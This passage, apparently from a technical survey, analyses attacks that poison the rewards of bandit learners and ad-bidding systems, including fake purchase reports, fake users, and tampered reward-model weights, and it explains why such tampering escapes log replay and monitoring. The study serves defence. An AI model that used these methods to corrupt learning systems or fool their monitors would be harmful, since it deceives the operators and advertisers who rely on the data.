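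Network operators have altered unencrypted web traffic for profit. Nakibly, Schcolnik and Rubin (2016), in *Website-Targeted False Content Injection by Network Operators*, monitored the unencrypted web traffic of more than 75,000 people at three universities and a company. They found operators sending forged replies alongside the website's genuine ones, and the visitor's computer accepted whichever arrived first. Most of the forgeries inserted advertisements. In one case, a forged reply led through a chain of advertising networks to an ad from Google's network. The study does not report any changes to rewards, but it shows that companies on the network path had the means and a commercial motive to tamper with unprotected traffic.

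Encryption protects a message only while it travels, so malware on the visitor's device can change it before encryption, and an intruder in the company's servers can change it after decryption. Garcelon and colleagues point out that taking over a device does not make it easy to fake a purchase, because the seller has its own evidence of payment. Even when the reward is a click, one infected device affects only one visitor's share of the data.

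### How realistic is access to the back end?

Microsoft treated stolen keys as a practical risk, since its advice to customers covers what to do after a key is stolen. Access to the systems behind the endpoint is harder to judge. To manipulate a company's bandit algorithm, an intruder needs write access to the system that handles the rewards. Breaking into another part of the company, such as its salary records, may not give the intruder that access.

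The research on reward manipulation includes no public case of an intruder rewriting a bandit algorithm's rewards. Its evidence comes from proofs, simulations and experiments on recorded data. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because an operator may mistake a successful attack for a change in visitors' tastes. Companies also typically do not publish the failures of deployed learning systems, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

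How many learners a break-in can affect depends partly on where the operator runs the system. MSN ran the Decision Service in its own account, but Microsoft also offered a hosted version in which several customers shared one join service. MSN also built a join service that several parts of its page shared. An intruder who could write to a shared join service might alter the rewards of many learners at once. Separate access controls for each customer could limit this, but Agarwal and colleagues do not describe any.

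### Why tamper with rewards instead of the output?

An attacker with full control of the servers could replace the model or overrule its choices to show the target, without needing to teach the learner that the target is better. Reward manipulation makes more sense for someone who can write to the reward data but not to the model. Anyone with a stolen Personalizer key can post rewards, and an employee who measures clicks may not have permission to change how the site selects ads.

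An attacker who could tamper with other parts of the system might still prefer to change rewards, because that is harder to detect. The Decision Service logs which model made each decision, so engineers can recompute the choice and compare it with the one in the log. This check would expose a replaced choice but not manipulated rewards, because the learner really did choose the attacker's target based on the records it received. Replaying the logs helped Agarwal and colleagues find lost data, but if the log contained false rewards from the start, replaying it reproduces the false result.

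Monitoring has the same weakness if it uses the same rewards. The Decision Service can estimate within seconds how the current policy compares with a safe default, and its designers suggest reverting to an earlier policy when the current one does worse. Falsified rewards would make the attacker's target look good in that comparison. An operator who also counts sales in a separate accounting system has a better chance of noticing the manipulation.

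Garcelon and colleagues describe a version of the attack that would be especially hard to spot in advertising. From the first round on, the attacker replaces each competitor's rewards with random values that average 0. A detector that looks for sudden shifts finds nothing because the statistical pattern of these rewards never changes, and very low rewards are normal for ads. The researchers suggest comparing new rewards with older data for the same arm. This would expose an attack on the competitor in the two-ad example, which already has a record of 50 clicks in 1,000 showings, but it would not help with an ad that was new when the attack began.

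The effect can also outlast the attacker's access. A manipulated output returns to normal once the operator removes the intruder, but a learner keeps using the false rewards until it discards them or genuine data outweigh them. On a news site, false rewards would probably matter little after two days, because most of the stories would have changed. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model trained on one day's MSN data got only 73% of the click rate of a fresh model on the next day, and 46% on the day after. MSN's learner also gave recent data more weight by resetting its learning rate every day. False rewards could last much longer in a shop that sells the same products all year.

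### Attacks that leave the rewards alone

An attacker without access to the rewards may be able to change another part of the record. Garcelon and colleagues also study an attacker who alters the context. They mainly attack LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses a linear formula to predict each arm's reward from numbers describing the visitor. When the learner is about to choose the competitor, the attacker multiplies those numbers by, say, 3. Visitors still click 5% of the time, but the learner associates that rate with numbers three times as large. For a visitor whose numbers are unaltered, it then predicts a rate of about 1.7%, below the target arm's 2%.

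This attacker needs a lower bound on the target's reward, which an advertiser could estimate from its own earlier campaigns. The attacker also has to predict the learner's choice, which requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and its current state. Random exploration makes that prediction unreliable, and in the experiments epsilon-greedy and linear Thompson sampling withstood the attack better than LinUCB. A system that limits the size of context values also limits how much the attacker can enlarge them.

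In a more limited version, the attacker has infected one person's computer and changes only that person's context, for example by altering cookies. Garcelon and colleagues think such changes would be harder to detect than false clicks. The attacker wants to control what the learner shows for that context, so the attack could matter to someone targeting a specific person even if it hardly affected the site as a whole.

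The attacker in Liu and Lai's study changes the action. When the learner chooses the competitor, the attacker shows the visitor a worse ad, and the learner attributes the poor response to the competitor. Against UCB, the number of swaps the attacker needs grows only as log T. MSN's editors could legitimately change the action too, by locking a story in place and overriding the algorithm's choice.

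Swapping actions is weaker than setting rewards, because every reward still comes from a real arm. In the two-ad example, the attack cannot work with that amount of tampering, because the server has no ad worse than the target to show in the competitor's place. If the server also had a third ad with a click rate of 1%, the attacker could show it whenever the learner chose the competitor. The competitor's recorded rate would then fall towards 1%, and the target would win because its real rate is 2%.

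In some systems, another program calculates the reward, so there is no user behaviour to tamper with. For example, developers use bandit algorithms to find the best of several AI image generators. Each generator is an arm, and a neural network called a reward model scores the images. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who makes small changes to the reward model's weights (the numbers that determine its scores) before the bandit algorithm starts. The attacker can read the stored images that the algorithm will use, but changes neither the images nor the algorithm.

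In one experiment, the attacker made small changes to the weights of two publicly available reward models, one that rates how attractive an image is and one that rates how well it matches its prompt. The arms were five image generators, and the attacker tried to stop the learner from choosing the best one. For about 80% of the prompts, the attack succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect, even when they were larger. Carefully chosen changes work because a reward model has many weights, and tiny adjustments to each can add up to a different ranking.

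The attacker doesn't need access once learning begins, but must get the operator to use the altered reward model, perhaps by publishing a modified copy of a popular model. The attacker also needs to know the order in which the learner will read the images. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled half of the learner's data, the attack's success rate fell substantially. An operator who downloads a reward model could also shuffle the data, and could check that the file matches the original developer's version.

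## When does a system accept a reward value chosen by an outsider?

An attacker can choose a system's reward values without stealing a key or breaking in if the system takes those values from visitors' own devices. Online advertising works this way on a large scale. When someone buys shoes online, the buyer's browser often reports the purchase and its price to the company that showed the ad. That company uses the report to decide whom to show the ad to next.

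### From an ad click to the next bid

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, collects these reports with the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that advertisers put on their own websites. Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026), in *PixelConfig*, reverse-engineered its settings and cite measurements that put it on about a quarter of all websites. A sale travels as follows:

1. Someone clicks an ad on Facebook, which adds a click identifier to the link.
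2. The shop's page loads the pixel, which stores the identifier in a cookie.
3. When the visitor buys something, the browser sends Meta the type of event (a purchase), its value and currency, the page's address and the cookies.
4. Meta matches the report to a Facebook account and credits the purchase to the ad.
5. Meta's system predicts who else is likely to buy, and bids for the chance to show them the ad.

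According to Meta's *Bidding Overview*, the effective bid depends on what the advertiser will pay and on the probability of a conversion, which means that a user takes the action the advertiser wants. Advertisers can also ask Meta to maximize the total value of conversions instead of their number. Meta's *Integration Guidance* explains that the system then weights each conversion in proportion to its reported value, so one $1,000 purchase counts as much as ten $100 purchases. Google Ads has a similar option, which sets a bid for each auction using the campaign's past performance and the context, according to Google's *About Maximize conversion value bidding*.

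This resembles a contextual bandit because the platform chooses whom to show an ad to, sees a reward only for those people, and adjusts. The reward can arrive days later, and Google's *About Smart Bidding using value-based bidding for Search and Shopping* recommends keeping the delay below seven days so that the bidder has a steady supply of data.

Unlike a bandit algorithm that compares the average rewards of a few arms, the platform sets a bid for each person and auction. Rival advertisers' bids also affect who sees the ad. A false purchase would probably change the platform's predictions for everyone who resembles the supposed buyer. Neither company's guidance for advertisers describes the learning algorithm or how much it explores, so Jun and colleagues' results for epsilon-greedy and UCB do not directly apply.

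A simplified version of the two-ad example shows why the value matters. Suppose one shop runs both ads and every order is worth $40. The competitor's 1,000 showings led to five purchases, or $0.20 per showing, and the target's 1,000 led to two, or $0.08. One invented purchase of $1,000 raises the target's average to $1.08, and a learner that compared plain averages would choose the target for about another 7,300 showings. If the learner counted only purchases, the attacker would have to invent four to put the target ahead.

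Real campaigns can have nearly as little data. For one of its value-based strategies, Google recommends at least 15 conversions in the last 30 days. At $40 each, 15 conversions total $600, less than the value of the one invented purchase.

### Why a reported purchase is not proof of a sale

The pixel runs on the visitor's device, so whoever controls the device controls what the browser reports, even if the report is encrypted. Meta's *Conversion Tracking* requires a value for every purchase and says it must represent a monetary amount, but the field accepts any whole or decimal number, and the report includes no proof of payment.

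Even a browser that no one has tampered with can report a sale that never happened. In one of Meta's examples, the browser reports a purchase when the visitor clicks the purchase button, possibly before the shop has charged the card. Advertisers can also have Meta count a conversion whenever someone views a certain page, such as a thank-you page.

Other advertising data have the same weakness. *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising* (Kline, Cahn and Barford, 2022) documents schemes that exploited it by passing off cheap ad space as space on more prestigious websites. The paper observes that ad delivery relies on browsers to report faithfully, and that campaign reports often depend completely on the details in the tracking request. *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) describes a similar problem among the companies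 that trade ad space, which had no way to check the details they passed to one another. Both papers concern where an ad appeared rather than what a customer bought.

### What advertisers have complained about

About six years ago, Mark complained in *FB Pixel fake purchase events*, a post on Meta's developer forum, that anyone could trigger a false purchase on a shop's website. Mark asked what would happen to a well-optimised campaign if someone sent a false purchase with a "ridiculous conversion value". According to Mark, Meta's business support had said that the damage was irreversible and that the only way to reset the figures was to delete the campaign or turn it off.

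Several people replied that they had the same problem. One had been earning four times what they spent on ads and blamed "pixel hackers" for a later loss of sales. This advertiser noticed that browsers were reporting more events than the shop's own server, although the two counts usually matched.

The posts do not show who sent the events or why. None includes a log, a count or the value of a false purchase. Some of the purchases came from product pages instead of the checkout, which could mean an attack or a wrongly installed pixel. The loss of sales may also have had a different cause.

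Advertisers can also suspect an attack when there is none. In the Shopify forum thread *Found weird domains in Facebook Ads Traffic Permissions*, a merchant reported about 40 unfamiliar domains connected to the shop's pixel and suspected something dubious. The one address quoted ends in "shopifypreview.com", which suggests a preview copy of a Shopify shop.

Almost no independent measurements exist. Ghani and colleagues studied the pixel's settings and what it collects on 18,000 health websites and 10,000 leading websites between 2017 and 2024, but they did not measure how much of the collected data is false. No public experiment appears to have tested how Meta's or Google's bidding responds to a single enormous purchase.

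### The spam in Google Analytics

Fake records did reach another Google product in large numbers: Google Analytics, which reports on a website's traffic. Its older version accepted data from any connected device through a set of rules called the Measurement Protocol, and the sender needed no password. Bots could copy a site's tracking code from its pages and send data straight to the site's Analytics account, according to Sucuri's *Malicious Google Analytics Referral Spam* (2015).

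*Understanding and eliminating referrer spam in Google Analytics* (veithen, 2015) explains that an ordinary page view reached Google as a web request with only a few required details, so a fake one was easy to make. Spammers sent fake requests to report visits that never took place and to name websites of their choice as the source. They never contacted the website they claimed was visited, so its server logs had no record of these visits.

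In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Filter out fake referrals and other Google Analytics spam*, spam accounted for eight of the ten largest sources of referred traffic. It raised the bounce rate, the share of visits that end after one page, from about 35% to almost 95%. Adding spam records can badly distort an average without changing any genuine records.

Websites relied on the same protocol to report their real visitors, as Ahava pointed out in *Google Analytics endpoint debugger*. If Google had required a password and websites had put it in their pages' code, a spammer could have read it by opening a page. The check would therefore have to take place on a server.

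The current Measurement Protocol requires a secret key, and Google's *Measurement Protocol reference* advises customers to replace it regularly to avoid spam. Google also warns against putting the key in website or app code, because outsiders could then send "arbitrary or spam data". It tells customers who want to send events from a browser to use its ordinary tracking tag.

That tag has to work in every visitor's browser, so Ahava's objection still applies to it. In *Best way to secure GA4 /g/collect endpoint in Stape?*, Riyaz described fake page views from data centres arriving through the address that browsers use, and asked how to secure it with an existing key. This is one customer's account, but it is consistent with how the system works, because the key protects reports sent from servers and doesn't restrict those sent through the browser's address.

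Google checks little of the data that a sender with the key submits. By default it rejects only malformed requests, and it returns a success code even when the data are wrong. Senders can also backdate an event by up to 72 hours.

In 2015 the fake visits distorted reports. False events can now also affect bidding, because customers can use Analytics data as conversions in Google Ads. Google's *Send Web events to GA4 using Measurement Protocol* suggests connecting the two products.

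### What stands in the attacker's way

A false purchase normally has to be credited to an ad before it can affect that ad's bids. Google credits conversions to earlier clicks, according to its *About data exclusions*, so a purchase with no ad click behind it should give the bidder no information about the ad. Meta needs to identify the buyer, and its *Best practices* warns developers that Meta may discard test events that do not match a Facebook or Meta account.

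An outsider therefore needs accounts that are shown the ad and has to click on it from them. The platform looks for more people like the buyer, so the attacker can mainly push the ad towards people who resemble those accounts. Meta also lets advertisers build audiences from tracked events and then finds similar users, so a false purchase might have some effect on those audiences even without a click.

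It is unclear whether a platform would ignore a reported purchase of a million dollars. Meta's guidance on value optimisation mentions no maximum and no filter for extreme values. A filter may still exist, since a company has good reason not to tell attackers where the limit is, but it would miss smaller exaggerations. Rooijmans's *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions* describes a client whose website accidentally reported about 40% of conversions at roughly 135% of their real value for three days. If those were typical orders, the total reported value was only about 14% too high, but Rooijmans considered the error serious enough to correct.

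The remedy was Google's data exclusions, which make the bidder ignore clicks from a chosen period. The advertiser has to notice the problem first. The tool also removes genuine data, because it works by period, campaign and device and cannot pick out one purchase. In Google's example, the advertiser has to exclude nine days of clicks because the reports were faulty for four days and there is a five-day delay between click and purchase.

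Advertisers can also restrict which websites can send events to their pixel. Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, notes that a pixel is often easy to find in a site's code and that anyone could add it to another site. Meta addresses this with an allow list. The pixel then accepts events only from the listed domains, according to Webflow, which provides website-building tools.

It is hard to tell how many advertisers have this protection. Yay! Forms' *How to configure traffic permissions for your Meta Pixel to allow events* describes accepting every domain as the default, while Pixelflow's *How to approve a domain in Meta Events Manager* warns that Meta may block a new domain until the owner approves it. An allow list also doesn't block false reports from visitors to the real shop, because the shop's domain is on the list.

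The shop's own server is a more reliable source, since it records whether a customer paid. Meta accepts purchase reports from servers through its Conversions API, which requires the sender to authenticate with an access token (Meta's *Conversions API End-to-End Implementation*). Meta's *Server Event Parameters* suggests using the order number as the event ID. A shop that compared the reported purchases with its own orders could then find an invented purchase, because it would have no matching order.

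Meta does not describe making that comparison. It recommends sending every purchase from both the browser and the server, and uses the event ID to avoid counting the sale twice. Meta's *Handling Duplicate Pixel and Conversions API Events* does not require a server report to confirm a browser report, and shops may send browser reports alone. An outsider can therefore still submit a value through the browser after a shop adds server reports, unless the shop also stops reporting purchases from the browser.

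When the browser and the server report the same purchase within five minutes of each other, Meta favours the browser's report. If the two reports do not differ meaningfully, it generally keeps whichever came first. Its documentation does not specify what happens when the browser reports a false price for a real purchase, such as $4,000 when the server reports $40.

Apple's Safari browser limits the values a shop can report. WebKit's *Private Click Measurement* describes a system that gives the shop four bits to describe a conversion, which allows only 16 values. The shop's server can also sign a token to vouch for the conversion. If the values ran from 0 to 15 and each step stood for $10, the largest possible report in the two-ad example would be $150. The invented $1,000 purchase could not be reported, but with so few sales, even $150 would put the target ahead, by $230 to $200.

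In many other privacy-preserving proposals, the browser contributes to a total and nobody sees the individual reports. *Fraud Mitigation in Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (Chairattana-Apirom, Tessaro and Tyagi, 2025) points out that such systems do not guarantee a correct total if users submit fraudulent reports. The web standards body W3C is drafting one of these systems, and its *Attribution Level 1* (2026) leaves websites responsible for managing errors, including fraud.

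### Any value, but only for the attacker's own visits

An outsider who has clicked on an ad can probably report a purchase of any value and choose when to report it. The report arrives by the normal route before the platform learns from it, and the shop may not notice unless it checks its orders. The outsider clearly lacks two of the five powers in the 2018 model. The outsider cannot see whom else the platform chose or what those people bought, and cannot overwrite the reports from those people's browsers.

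This makes the attack a form of fake-data injection, with an unusual advantage over the fake users that Zeng, He and colleagues studied. Those users submit valid ratings, so each one can move an average only a little. A purchase value has no published maximum, so one record might move the average as much as hundreds of those ratings would.

The attacker can use that advantage to promote a target but hardly to suppress a competitor. Invented purchases raise the target's average reward, but the competitor's genuine purchases stay in the data. A negative purchase might cancel them, but Meta's documentation is unclear on whether the system would accept one. Clicking on the competitor's ad without buying would also lower its average, though this is ordinary click fraud and needs many clicks. Advertisers are better placed to suppress rewards. Tang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered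 Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning*, note that an advertiser who pays a commission on each sale may under-report sales to save money.

The motive depends on who sends the false purchase. A rival shop gains only indirectly, when the victim spends its budget on people who will not buy. A website that shows ads for a commission on each sale can collect that commission on an invented purchase, which may also make the site's visitors look more valuable to the bidder.

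## What can an attacker do who can only add fake users?

Most user feedback, unlike a purchase report, has a fixed range, such as click or no click, or one to five stars. An attacker with only fake accounts has to stay within that range.

Zeng and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on fake-data injection (revised in 2026) that the older threat model overstates this attacker's control over real feedback and understates their freedom to invent records. For example, a fake customer can review a restaurant that the learner has not recommended for weeks.

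### What a fake click is worth

In the two-ad example, the competitor has 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and the target has 20. Each fake visitor who sees the competitor's ad and doesn't click adds a reward of 0. The competitor's average falls below the target's 2% once its 50 clicks are spread over more than 2,500 showings, so the attacker needs 1,501 fake non-clicks. Matching the effect of the single −30 record takes this many because each 0 is only 0.02 below the target's average, and 1,500 times 0.02 is 30.

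A fake click on the target exceeds the 5% line by 0.95, so 32 of them lift the target above 5%. Genuine showings then dilute this lead. Holding the target above 5% through 100,000 genuine showings at a 2% click rate takes about 3,158 fake clicks, whereas an attacker who could choose the reward value needed only one record with a value slightly above 3,000. For a learner that compares plain averages, promotion alone needs fewer fakes than suppression alone until the target has had about 47,500 genuine showings.

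With star ratings, unlike click rates, it can take fewer fake reviews to push the leading item down than to lift its rival above it. Suppose two restaurants have 1,000 reviews each, averaging 4.2 and 3.8 stars. An attacker needs 143 one-star reviews to pull the first below 3.8, but 501 five-star reviews to lift the second above 4.2. A bad review moves these averages much further than a good one because they are already close to the top of the scale. Click rates are usually close to zero, so a fake user who doesn't click hardly lowers them.

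Zeng and colleagues point out that not all the fake records need to have the lowest value. A mixture looks more natural but takes more records. If 1% of the fake visitors clicked on the competitor's ad, the attacker would need 3,001 fake visitors instead of 1,501.

### Keeping UCB away from the competitor

These numbers only put the target's average ahead. A learner that explores will still try the competitor again, so the attacker has to push the competitor's average lower. For UCB, Zeng and colleagues use this threshold:

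threshold = target's average − 2β(n) − 3σδ₀

The first margin, 2β(n), comes from Jun and colleagues' adaptive attack. The second covers the competitor's uncertainty bonus. In it, σ again measures the noise in the rewards, and the attacker picks δ₀. Zeng and colleagues proved in their suppression lemma that once the competitor's average is at or below the threshold, UCB will very probably not choose it again before round exp(Nδ₀²), where N is the competitor's number of records. Fake records count towards N, so they shrink the competitor's bonus as well as its average, whereas overwriting a record changes only the average.

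In the one-batch attack, the attacker waits until the competitor has log T/δ₀² records, which puts exp(Nδ₀²) at or beyond the end of the run. The attacker then adds this many fake records with the lowest possible reward:

competitor's records so far × (competitor's average − threshold) / (threshold − lowest reward)

A large batch of bad reviews may set off an alarm, so Zeng and colleagues also designed a rate-limited attack. It adds at most a fixed number of fakes to each arm at a time and then pauses. They calculate the length of the pause so that the learner does not return to the competitor before the next batch arrives.

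They tested both attacks on UCB with ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, which they converted to 0 or 1. The target was the least popular film, and the rate-limited attacker added at most ten fakes to a film at a time. After a million records, genuine and fake together, both attacks had made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time. With these settings the attacker waits for 346 records on each of the nine competitors, and those 3,114 early choices account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

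When the researchers added the same number of fakes to each film at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time, probably because most of the fakes came too late. A batch large enough to outweigh 346 genuine ratings has little effect on a film that already has hundreds of thousands.

The same attacks worked on Thompson sampling, which chose the target 99.99% of the time after an average of 17.65 fake records. An attacker who could put any value into a fake record needed nine, one for each competing arm, so the limits on rewards only about doubled the number in this test. However, the conditions favored the attacker because the arms' average rewards ranged from 0.45 to 0.9, with very little noise.

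The rate-limited attack is guaranteed to work only if even the first batch pushes the competitor's index below the target's. In the two-ad example, ten fake non-clicks lower the competitor's average only from 5% to 4.95%. The learner would therefore keep showing the competitor between batches, and each of those genuine showings would add 1.5 to the number of fakes the attacker needs.

Epsilon-greedy causes a similar problem because its random picks never depend on the averages. Zeng and colleagues therefore have the attacker outweigh the competitor's future genuine rewards as well as its past ones. With ε fixed at 10%, the competitor would get about 5,000 of the next 100,000 showings and earn about 250 clicks. The attacker would need about 9,000 fake non-clicks to keep the competitor's average below 2% to the end.

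### How much room does a click rate leave?

Suppression works only if the threshold is higher than the lowest possible reward. For clicks that reward is 0, so the target's average must be larger than the two margins combined. In the film experiment the second margin alone was 0.3, so even the least popular film must have had an average above 30%. For an ad with a 2% click rate, the two margins would have to total less than 0.02.

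With σ at 0.5 and a 5% risk of failure, the first margin alone takes up that 2% until the target has had about 143,000 genuine showings with two ads, as in Jun and colleagues' attack, or about 152,000 with ten. Even at that point, nothing is left for the second margin. Splitting the 2% equally between the margins raises the requirement to about 632,000 showings. In a run of a million rounds, the attacker would also have to wait until the competitor had about 311,000 records, and by then the run would be nearly over.

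The condition in Zeng and colleagues' main theorem is stricter still. It uses three times the margin of error after a single showing. For two arms that is about 4.7, so no reward between 0 and 1 can satisfy the condition. The attack itself only needs the threshold to be positive at the time of injection, which is why it could succeed on the film ratings.

Part of the difficulty comes from the noise setting, which suits a reward that is 1 about half of the time. Rare clicks vary less. *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives the smallest valid value of σ² for a 0-or-1 reward with average μ:

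σ² = (1 − 2μ) / (2 log((1 − μ)/μ))

At a click rate of 2%, this is about 0.123 instead of 0.25, so the first margin shrinks to 0.02 after about 67,000 showings of the target instead of 143,000. To use this value, an attacker must know that the target's click rate is low, which an advertiser usually knows about its own ad.

A different kind of bound would help more. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, replaced UCB's bonus with a bound that fits 0-or-1 rewards more closely. It measures how surprising an observed average p would be if the true average were q:

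d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The attacker can treat q as implausible when n × d(p, q) exceeds a chosen limit. With the same 5% risk as before, 20 clicks in 1,000 showings let the attacker rule out a true click rate below about 0.35%. The attacker could therefore aim below that rate straight away, but would need about 13,500 fake non-clicks to push the competitor that low, and more to guard against a later run of bad luck for the target. Zeng and colleagues' proofs do not use this kind of bound.

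All of these conditions are about guarantees. An attacker who accepts a higher risk of failure can act much sooner.

Real click rates are often well below 2%. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues published a week of records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion shopping site, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). The site used Thompson sampling to recommend clothes, and visitors clicked on 0.50% to 0.67% of the items the algorithm chose. At a 0.5% click rate, with 80 items and the standard noise setting, the first margin alone would require about 3.1 million showings of the target. The largest of the site's three campaigns had 80 items but only about 152,000 records per item for the week.

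A low average reward for the target also hinders attackers who can overwrite genuine records. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) analyses a simple attack that sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. The number of changes grows only as log T, but the bound on it is also inversely proportional to the square, or a higher power, of the target's average reward. Lowering that average from 50% to 2% multiplies the bound by at least 625.

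### Why the cheapest attack promotes the target

When there is so little room for suppression, the attacker can gain more by first making the target look better. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues worked out the best combination of boosting and suppression for an attacker who can only add to the historical log. This attacker can read the genuine log and knows the learner's algorithm and how long it will run.

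Against UCB, the attacker chooses a height ρ above the lowest possible reward. Fake top rewards keep the target's average above that height until the end of the run. Fake bottom rewards give each competitor so many records that its uncertainty bonus becomes too small to lift it past the target. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a target whose average is close to 0, the attacker needs roughly:

- Tρ fake records for the target
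- 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ² fake records for all competitors together

Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the target's fakes and cuts its competitors' fakes by about 2%, so the total is smallest when the target gets twice as many fakes as all its competitors combined. This minimum grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack can make UCB choose the target in every round with substantially fewer fakes, and that any attack that does so with about this many must give about two-thirds of them to the target. If the attacker lets UCB make a limited number of other choices, a lasting share of the fakes must still go to the target.

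The result applies to targets whose average is well below (K log T/T)^(1/3). With ten arms, this threshold is about 5% for a million rounds and 0.6% for a billion, so many ads would be near or below it. When the target's average is clearly higher and this is evident from the genuine log, the attacker hardly needs to promote the target, and the total grows only as K log T.

The two-ad example shows the benefit of combining the two methods. The table gives what an attacker would need, after each ad has been shown 1,000 times, to keep the target ahead for about 100,000 rounds if the target's click rate stays at 2%. The UCB column uses the version Jun and colleagues studied, with σ = 0.5.

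| Method | Learner that compares plain averages | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one record of the competitor | Value of −30 | Value of about −175 |
| Overwrite one record of the target | Value slightly above 3,000 | Value of about 17,300 |
| Add fake non-clicks on the competitor | 1,501 records | About 21,500 records |
| Add fake clicks on the target | 3,158 records | About 21,700 records |
| Add the cheapest mix of both | About 1,480 records | About 8,900 records |

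Combining fake clicks with fake non-clicks barely reduces the total needed when the algorithm uses plain averages. Against UCB, the combination takes about 4,800 fake clicks and 4,100 fake non-clicks, less than half of what either method needs alone. The fake clicks raise the target's index, so the competitor's bonus does not have to shrink as far.

The number of fakes can be very large, even though it grows more slowly than T. For ten arms and a million rounds, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives about 124,000 fakes, or 12% of all records. For a billion rounds, it gives about 14 million, or 1.4%.

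They tested the attack on MovieLens films, counting a rating of at least four stars as 1 and anything lower as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, and the competitors were the most-rated other films. UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repetition. When an attacker could instead change real feedback, setting every competitor's reward to 0 as the learner ran, UCB still chose the competitors in nearly half of a million rounds. Their averages had fallen to 0, but *Glitter*'s was only 1.6%, and UCB needs a great many tries to tell those apart.

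The best share of fakes to put on the target depends on how the learner explores. The Thompson sampling attack also puts about two-thirds there. Against epsilon-greedy, the best share is half, because extra records cannot reduce the learner's random picks. With ten arms, a million rounds and exploration that shrinks over time, the formula for epsilon-greedy gives about 30,600 fakes, far fewer than for UCB.

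The starting logs in these tests would look very strange to an operator. In the *Glitter* experiment, each film had five genuine ratings, so a log with ten films would contain 50 genuine records and more than 120,000 fake ones. The epsilon-greedy analysis assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner treats all of its starting data as genuine and that their results assume a small genuine log. More genuine records would make the averages harder to move but would also shrink the uncertainty bonuses. The researchers leave open how this would change the best attack.

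### Ranked lists with clicks

Many services show a ranked list instead of a single item. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed attacks for this setting in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*. (This is a different Zuo from the one who proved the near-optimal attacks on UCB.) They motivate the work with malicious users who generate clicks, but their attacker sees each list and overwrites real users' clicks. An attacker with only fake accounts couldn't do this, because it requires access to the reward join or the stored data.

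The attacker can record only 0 or 1, so Jun and colleagues' method can fail by requiring a fractional change, such as 0.3, or a change larger than 1. Zuo and colleagues start with the case of a single recommended item and solve both problems by relaxing the attacker's goal. When the attacker cannot push a competitor below the latest estimate for the target, it uses the most recent threshold that was achievable. Zuo and colleagues proved that the attacker can then always meet this threshold by erasing a click or leaving it alone.

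The total change to rewards still grows as log T, but low click rates weaken this guarantee too, because the attacker has to choose a gap between the target and its competitors that is smaller than the target's own average. For a gap of one percentage point and a million rounds, the bound allows the learner to choose each competitor about 414,000 times. With ten arms, the limits for the nine competitors add up to more than a million, so the bound does not ensure that the learner ever chooses the target.

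When the system recommends a list of several items, the attacker picks other items to fill the list alongside the target and makes everything outside this group look worse than the group. One version of the attack assumes that users look at each position with a known probability. If only one user in five looks at the last position, the bound on how often the system chooses items outside the group is 25 times as large as it would be if everyone looked. Another version assumes that users read from the top and stop at their first click. Erasing a click would suggest that the user read on, so the attacker may move the click to one of the group's items further down.

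A general version of the attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm. The attacker erases each click on an item outside the group with a probability estimated from the click rates. If the competitor's click rate is 5% and the target's is 2%, that probability is about 60%. An attacker on the network would have to block the same share of clicks.

Zuo and colleagues tested the first of these versions over 100,000 rounds, in simulations with 16 items and on 100 MovieLens films. The attack promoted the target about as well as an attacker who erased every click outside the group, while changing the rewards 50% less in the simulations and 40% less on MovieLens. The simulated click probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1, far above those at ZOZOTOWN. A later paper, *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025), studies attacks on ranked lists that don't require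 observing the feedback, but leaves general models of user clicks to future work.

### Can a fake user choose the arm?

Zeng and colleagues assume that fake users can choose any arm. This is realistic for reviews if the system lets people rate items it did not recommend to them. A fake customer can then look up a competitor's restaurant and give it one star.

But real customers may also find the competitor through a friend or a search engine and review it, even if the learner never recommends it again. Zeng and colleagues assume in their main analysis that genuine feedback arrives only for the arm the learner chooses. They note that if genuine feedback on other arms keeps arriving at a steady rate, the number of fakes may have to grow in proportion to T. With the two restaurants rated 4.2 and 3.8, the attacker would have to add a one-star review for about every seven genuine reviews of the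 competitor, for as long as genuine reviews kept arriving.

In a feed or an ad slot, the learner chooses what a fake visitor sees. As Saito and colleagues explain, the system observes results only for the items it shows. A fake click on an ad that never appeared would have no event ID for the reward join to match. ZOZOTOWN showed three items at a time. If it had picked them at random from the 80 in its largest campaign, a fake visitor would have needed about 27 page views, on average, to see a particular item once. Thompson sampling shows unpopular items, the kind this attacker wants to promote, less often than random selection would.

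Fake visitors can still reverse the ranking by clicking on the target whenever it appears and ignoring the competitor. If 3% of all visitors to the ad server are fake, the target's click rate among new showings rises to 4.94% and the competitor's falls to 4.85%. The attacker therefore needs about 3% fake traffic and has to keep sending it, or genuine clicks will gradually restore the old order.

Overcoming the existing records takes more fake visits. If 5% of visitors are fake and epsilon-greedy explores 10% of the time, the target overtakes the competitor after about 26,000 visits. About 1,300 of those visits are fake, and the target is shown in only about 65 of them. An attacker who could choose the arm would need 32 fake clicks to put the target ahead.

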